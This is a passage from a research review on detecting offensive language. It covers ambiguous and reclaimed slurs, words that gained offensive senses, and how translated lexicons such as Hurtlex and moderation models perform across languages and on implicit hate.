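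*PejorativITy* (Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2024) studied 24 ambiguous Italian words that people use to insult women, such as "balena", which means "whale" but can also mean a fat woman. The team labelled 1,200 tweets containing these words and fine-tuned a model to detect misogyny, which reached an average F1 of 0.68 on the two classes. They then had a second model decide whether each ambiguous word was pejorative, and replaced the word with an unambiguous one. This raised F1 to 0.77, or to 0.87 when humans made the decisions instead. The test set had only 96 tweets, but the size of the gain suggests that word sense caused many of the errors.

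Word-list studies that average a word's hidden states over several contexts mix its senses. If a share $q$ of the contexts use the word pejoratively, the projection of the average is

$$\bar{s} = q\,s_P + (1-q)\,s_N$$

where $s_P$ and $s_N$ are the average projections of the pejorative and neutral uses. A word that scores 1 as an insult and 0 otherwise gets 0.5 if half of its contexts are insulting. A mild insult that scores 0.5 in every context gets the same result. The average also depends on where the contexts come from, because an extremist forum and an encyclopedia use "snowflake" in its two senses in different proportions. Scoring each use separately avoids the problem, but then someone has to label the uses.

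### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a targeted group sometimes use a slur among themselves to express pride or closeness. The surrounding text may not show who is speaking, so these uses can be harder to recognize than a second dictionary meaning.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 300 posts, 100 each with a slur for Black people, a slur for gay men and a slur for women. For each slur, six to nine members of the targeted community judged the posts. Their agreement was low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.06 for the slur for Black people, 0.15 for the one for gay men and 0.21 for the one for women.

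Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, used these posts to audit four general-purpose language models, four moderation systems and Perspective API. The general-purpose models had to decide whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory. For systems that only report whether a text is harmful, the researchers counted "harmful" as "derogatory". They compared the answers with the annotators' majority vote using Cohen's kappa:

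$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Over all 300 posts, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the slur for women. For the slur for Black people, it was negative for nearly every system and at most 0.04. WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been more accurate than most of the audited systems.

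The audit shows that these systems handle reclaimed slurs badly, though probably less badly than its results suggest. The systems did best on the slur the annotators agreed about most and worst on the one they agreed about least, so unreliable labels could explain part of the difference between slurs. With only 100 posts per slur, a kappa of −0.1 is also compatible with no relation. Most of the systems, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from 2024, and current models may do better.

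The annotators and the models also received different instructions. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the targeted group, but the models' basic prompt did not include this assumption. A second prompt included it and also defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". With that prompt, the F1 score for reclaimed uses rose for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation model, but fell for two other models. Chance and Chang attribute the changes to the definitions, but the assumption about the author could have caused some of the gain.

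The same post can deserve different labels depending on who wrote it. Chance and colleagues showed annotators posts containing one of three slurs and asked whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and again if the author did not. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores matched the answers about outsiders more closely than the answers about group members.

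No probe can recover the speaker's identity if the text contains no sign of it, because identical texts produce identical hidden states. Suppose that group members write 60% of the posts with a certain wording, and that the wording is harmful only when outsiders use it. A probe given only the text can then classify at most 60% of these posts correctly. This limit applies even if slurs keep their meaning across contexts, because the offence can still depend on the speaker.

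Some posts contain clues, but these differ between languages. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) describes a system for detecting reclaimed slurs in English, Italian and Spanish. The system's errors in English mostly involved irony, hypothetical statements and theoretical discussion. In Italian, it mainly missed reclaimed uses in intimate conversation between group members.

### Words that become insults

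A word's harm can also change over time. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, looked for English words that had gained or lost an offensive sense. They combined nine lexicons, including Hurtlex and Hatebase, and narrowed the list in several steps:

| Step | Words left |
|---|---|
| Combined lexicons | 21,263 |
| Removing plurals, very short words and words without a suitable Wiktionary entry | 6,696 |
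| Requiring both an offensive and a neutral sense, and moderate frequency in old and new texts | 2,503 |
| Having a language model check the definitions without seeing the word | 522 |
| Having two models judge the words by early 20th-century and modern standards | 23 |
| Checking by hand | 19 |

The final 19 words are 0.09% of the original list, but this figure does not measure the share of harmful words that change, because the early steps removed words for unrelated reasons, such as being plural or too common. The team also knew five of the 19 in advance, including "karen" and "snowflake", and used them to check that the filters worked.

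The step for detecting change was unreliable. Two runs of the same model shared about 20% of the words they selected, and runs of different models shared about 5%. The team therefore ran each model ten times, pooled its selections and kept the words that both models had selected at least once. This made false discoveries less likely but could have missed many real changes.

All 19 words gained an offensive sense while keeping their neutral one. Franzese and colleagues attribute this pattern to their sources. The old texts are newspapers from 1770 to 1964, which rarely printed abuse, while the modern texts include about 50 million posts from extremist forums. For the same reason, some of the changes may not be real. "Swine" is among the 19, although English speakers have used it as an insult for centuries. These sources are also unlikely to reveal slurs that have become less offensive, such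 as "queer".

*HALTT* does not establish how often words change, but even a few changed words can distort a study. A researcher using a list from before "karen" became an insult might class it as neutral, then mark a model wrong for correctly associating it with insults. Only three years after Dinu and colleagues published their lexicon, Muti and colleagues found that its gender-related insults were mostly outdated or missing.

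The 19 words could also be useful for testing whether a direction represents offence or only the word itself, because *HALTT* defines both their neutral and offensive senses. If the direction represents offence, "snowflake" should score higher in an insult than in a weather report; if it represents only the word, the scores should be the same.

### Translated lists and dialects

Hurtlex covers dozens of languages because its makers translated an Italian list. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested Hurtlex in 11 languages alongside a toxicity classifier and three models trained for moderation. They used short test sentences from HateCheck and its multilingual version. About 900 sentences per language were harmless but resembled hate, such as replies that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. About 140 expressed hate without slurs, profanity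 or explicit insults.

The team removed very common words from the conservative version of Hurtlex, then flagged any sentence that contained one of the remaining words. The table compares this test with Qwen3Guard-8B, one of the moderation models, in six of the languages.

| Language | Hurtlex: harmless flagged | Hurtlex: hate missed | Qwen3Guard-8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard-8B: hate missed |
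|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% | 60.7% | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Mandarin | 41.5% | 54.3% | 23.0% | 24.3% |
| Italian | 32.5% | 75.0% | 26.1% | 11.4% |
| Polish | 13.6% | 85.0% | 31.1% | 18.6% |
| Arabic | 4.3% | 100% | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0% | 100% | 19.9% | 77.1% |

In English, Hurtlex flagged a larger share of the harmless sentences than of the hateful ones. Almost any word list would do badly on this test, because the harmless sentences contain misleading words and the hateful sentences contain no obviously hateful ones. The result therefore doesn't show that Hurtlex would do worse than chance on ordinary hate speech.

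In languages where the lexicon flagged a larger share of harmless sentences, it tended to miss a smaller share of hate (rank correlation −0.91 across the 11 languages). Sabadin and colleagues conclude that the lexicon's coverage of a language determines which kind of error is more common. The original list was Italian, but its English translation matched more sentences, both harmless and hateful, than the Italian list did.

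The failures in Hindi and Arabic may come mostly from how words are written rather than which words the list contains. Hurtlex's Hindi entries are in the native script, while the test sentences use Latin letters, so no word could match. Arabic attaches words such as "the" and "and" to the next word, so a search for exact matches could miss listed words.

Probes built from Hurtlex in several languages could have similar problems. Weaker separation in Arabic, for example, might come from the model, the translation or the handling of word forms. Translation can also lose the insult entirely. Dinu and colleagues give the example of the Romanian word for "crow", which is also a slur for people of colour, unlike the English word. Native speakers would need to check the list before a researcher could attribute a difference between languages to the model.

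Sabadin and colleagues also measured how well each system ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones. The two larger moderation models had an average AUC of 0.81 in nine languages, but 0.54 to 0.59 in Arabic and Hindi. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the systems did reliably worse than individual native speakers. Developers built the moderation models to judge requests to chatbots, though, so this task was outside their intended use.

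Within a single language, dialect can cause similar errors. Sabadin and colleagues did not test this, but they cite a 2019 study in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Its annotators labelled fewer tweets offensive when they knew the likely dialect, so the bias came partly from the training labels. Another study they cite found that a toxicity-scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts more toxic than those of white nationalists. A lexicon that draws on labels like these could list ordinary dialect words or friendly banter as harmful, and a probe that reproduced the mistake would appear accurate.

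### Harm without listed words

Sabadin and colleagues argue that grooming, fraud and coercion often contain no harmful words. They cite an analysis of 24 chat logs between convicted groomers and adults posing as children, in which the groomers built trust through praise, small talk and personal questions. In an example they invented, "don't tell your mum about our chats" could come from an unknown adult or from an older sibling planning a surprise present.

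The paper's experiments do not test this argument. The team found no public dataset that pairs grooming, coercion or scam messages with harmless counterparts, so it is unknown how often such messages avoid listed words, or whether a system that looks for behaviour would work equally well across languages. All three researchers disclose ties to a company that develops such systems.

Dinu and colleagues found words from their lexicon in only 8 of 1,970 racist tweets and 897 of 3,378 sexist ones. A test based on this lexicon would have missed nearly all of the racist tweets, though a broader list would have matched more.

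Language-model embeddings contain some information about hate that uses no explicit insults. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (*Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, 2025) trained a classifier on frozen embeddings from NV-Embed, a model with 7 billion parameters. The dataset had 5,460 tweets with implicit hate and 13,206 harmless ones, all from accounts of US extremist groups. They call the method linear probing, but the classifier was a small neural network with a hidden layer.

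Accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 70.7% for labelling every tweet harmless. Fine-tuning the embedding model as well raised accuracy only to 84.0%, but the difference was larger on new data. The table gives the average F1 over the two classes after training on the extremist tweets.

| Test data | Frozen embeddings | Fine-tuned embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| New tweets from the same dataset | 79.8 | 81.2 |
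| SBIC, posts with social biases | 72.7 | 77.0 |
| DynaHate, posts written to fool a classifier | 65.6 | 72.6 |
| ToxiGen, machine-written statements about minorities | 76.6 | 84.8 |

The frozen embeddings therefore support a distinction that partly carries over to other datasets, but topic may account for some of it. The fine-tuned classifier recognized hateful tweets about deporting immigrants well, but it also tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people. It gave a sentence calling Muslims stupid a hate probability of 0.68, compared with 0.41 when the subject was "they". The higher score may be right, since insulting a religious group is closer to hate speech, but it could also come from the word "Muslims" alone. Testing neutral sentences about the same groups would help distinguish the two explanations.

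Tweets like these could also show whether a direction built from slurs misses implicit hate. Suppose the direction failed to separate implicitly hateful tweets from harmless ones on the same topics, but a classifier trained on the same hidden states succeeded. The model would then contain information about hate that the slur list had missed.

### The case for keeping lists

A practical advantage of word lists is that their errors are much easier to trace than those of neural classifiers. Sabadin and colleagues could see that Hurtlex had caught implicit hate mainly through words such as "gay" and "black", and that the same words had caused many of its false alarms. A researcher can remove such a word and repeat the test.

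A fixed list also gives the same result every time. The language models in *HALTT* selected different words from one run to the next, and Google retrained Perspective without announcing it. Lists are also faster than moderation models. Sabadin and colleagues ran Hurtlex on every sentence, but in most languages they ran the moderation models on only a sample of the harmless sentences because those models were slower.

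A list may be enough for studying words whose offence is stable. *LISTN* (De Kock, 2024) examined anti-women communities on Reddit, whose language includes many derogatory terms. Over nine months of 2018, the vectors of the communities' own terms changed less than those of other words of similar frequency. However, nine months is a short period, and the method discouraged large month-to-month changes for all words. De Kock also notes that manual lists are expensive to update and miss many terms.

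Researchers can check whether a word's meaning is stable before they use it. Muti and colleagues wanted ambiguous words, so they searched Twitter for each candidate and dropped 14 that people used in only one way. A study that needs unambiguous insults could instead keep only the words that people always use pejoratively. If all 50 uses in a random sample are pejorative, the share of other uses is below 6%, with 95% confidence. That figure applies only to the community and period sampled.
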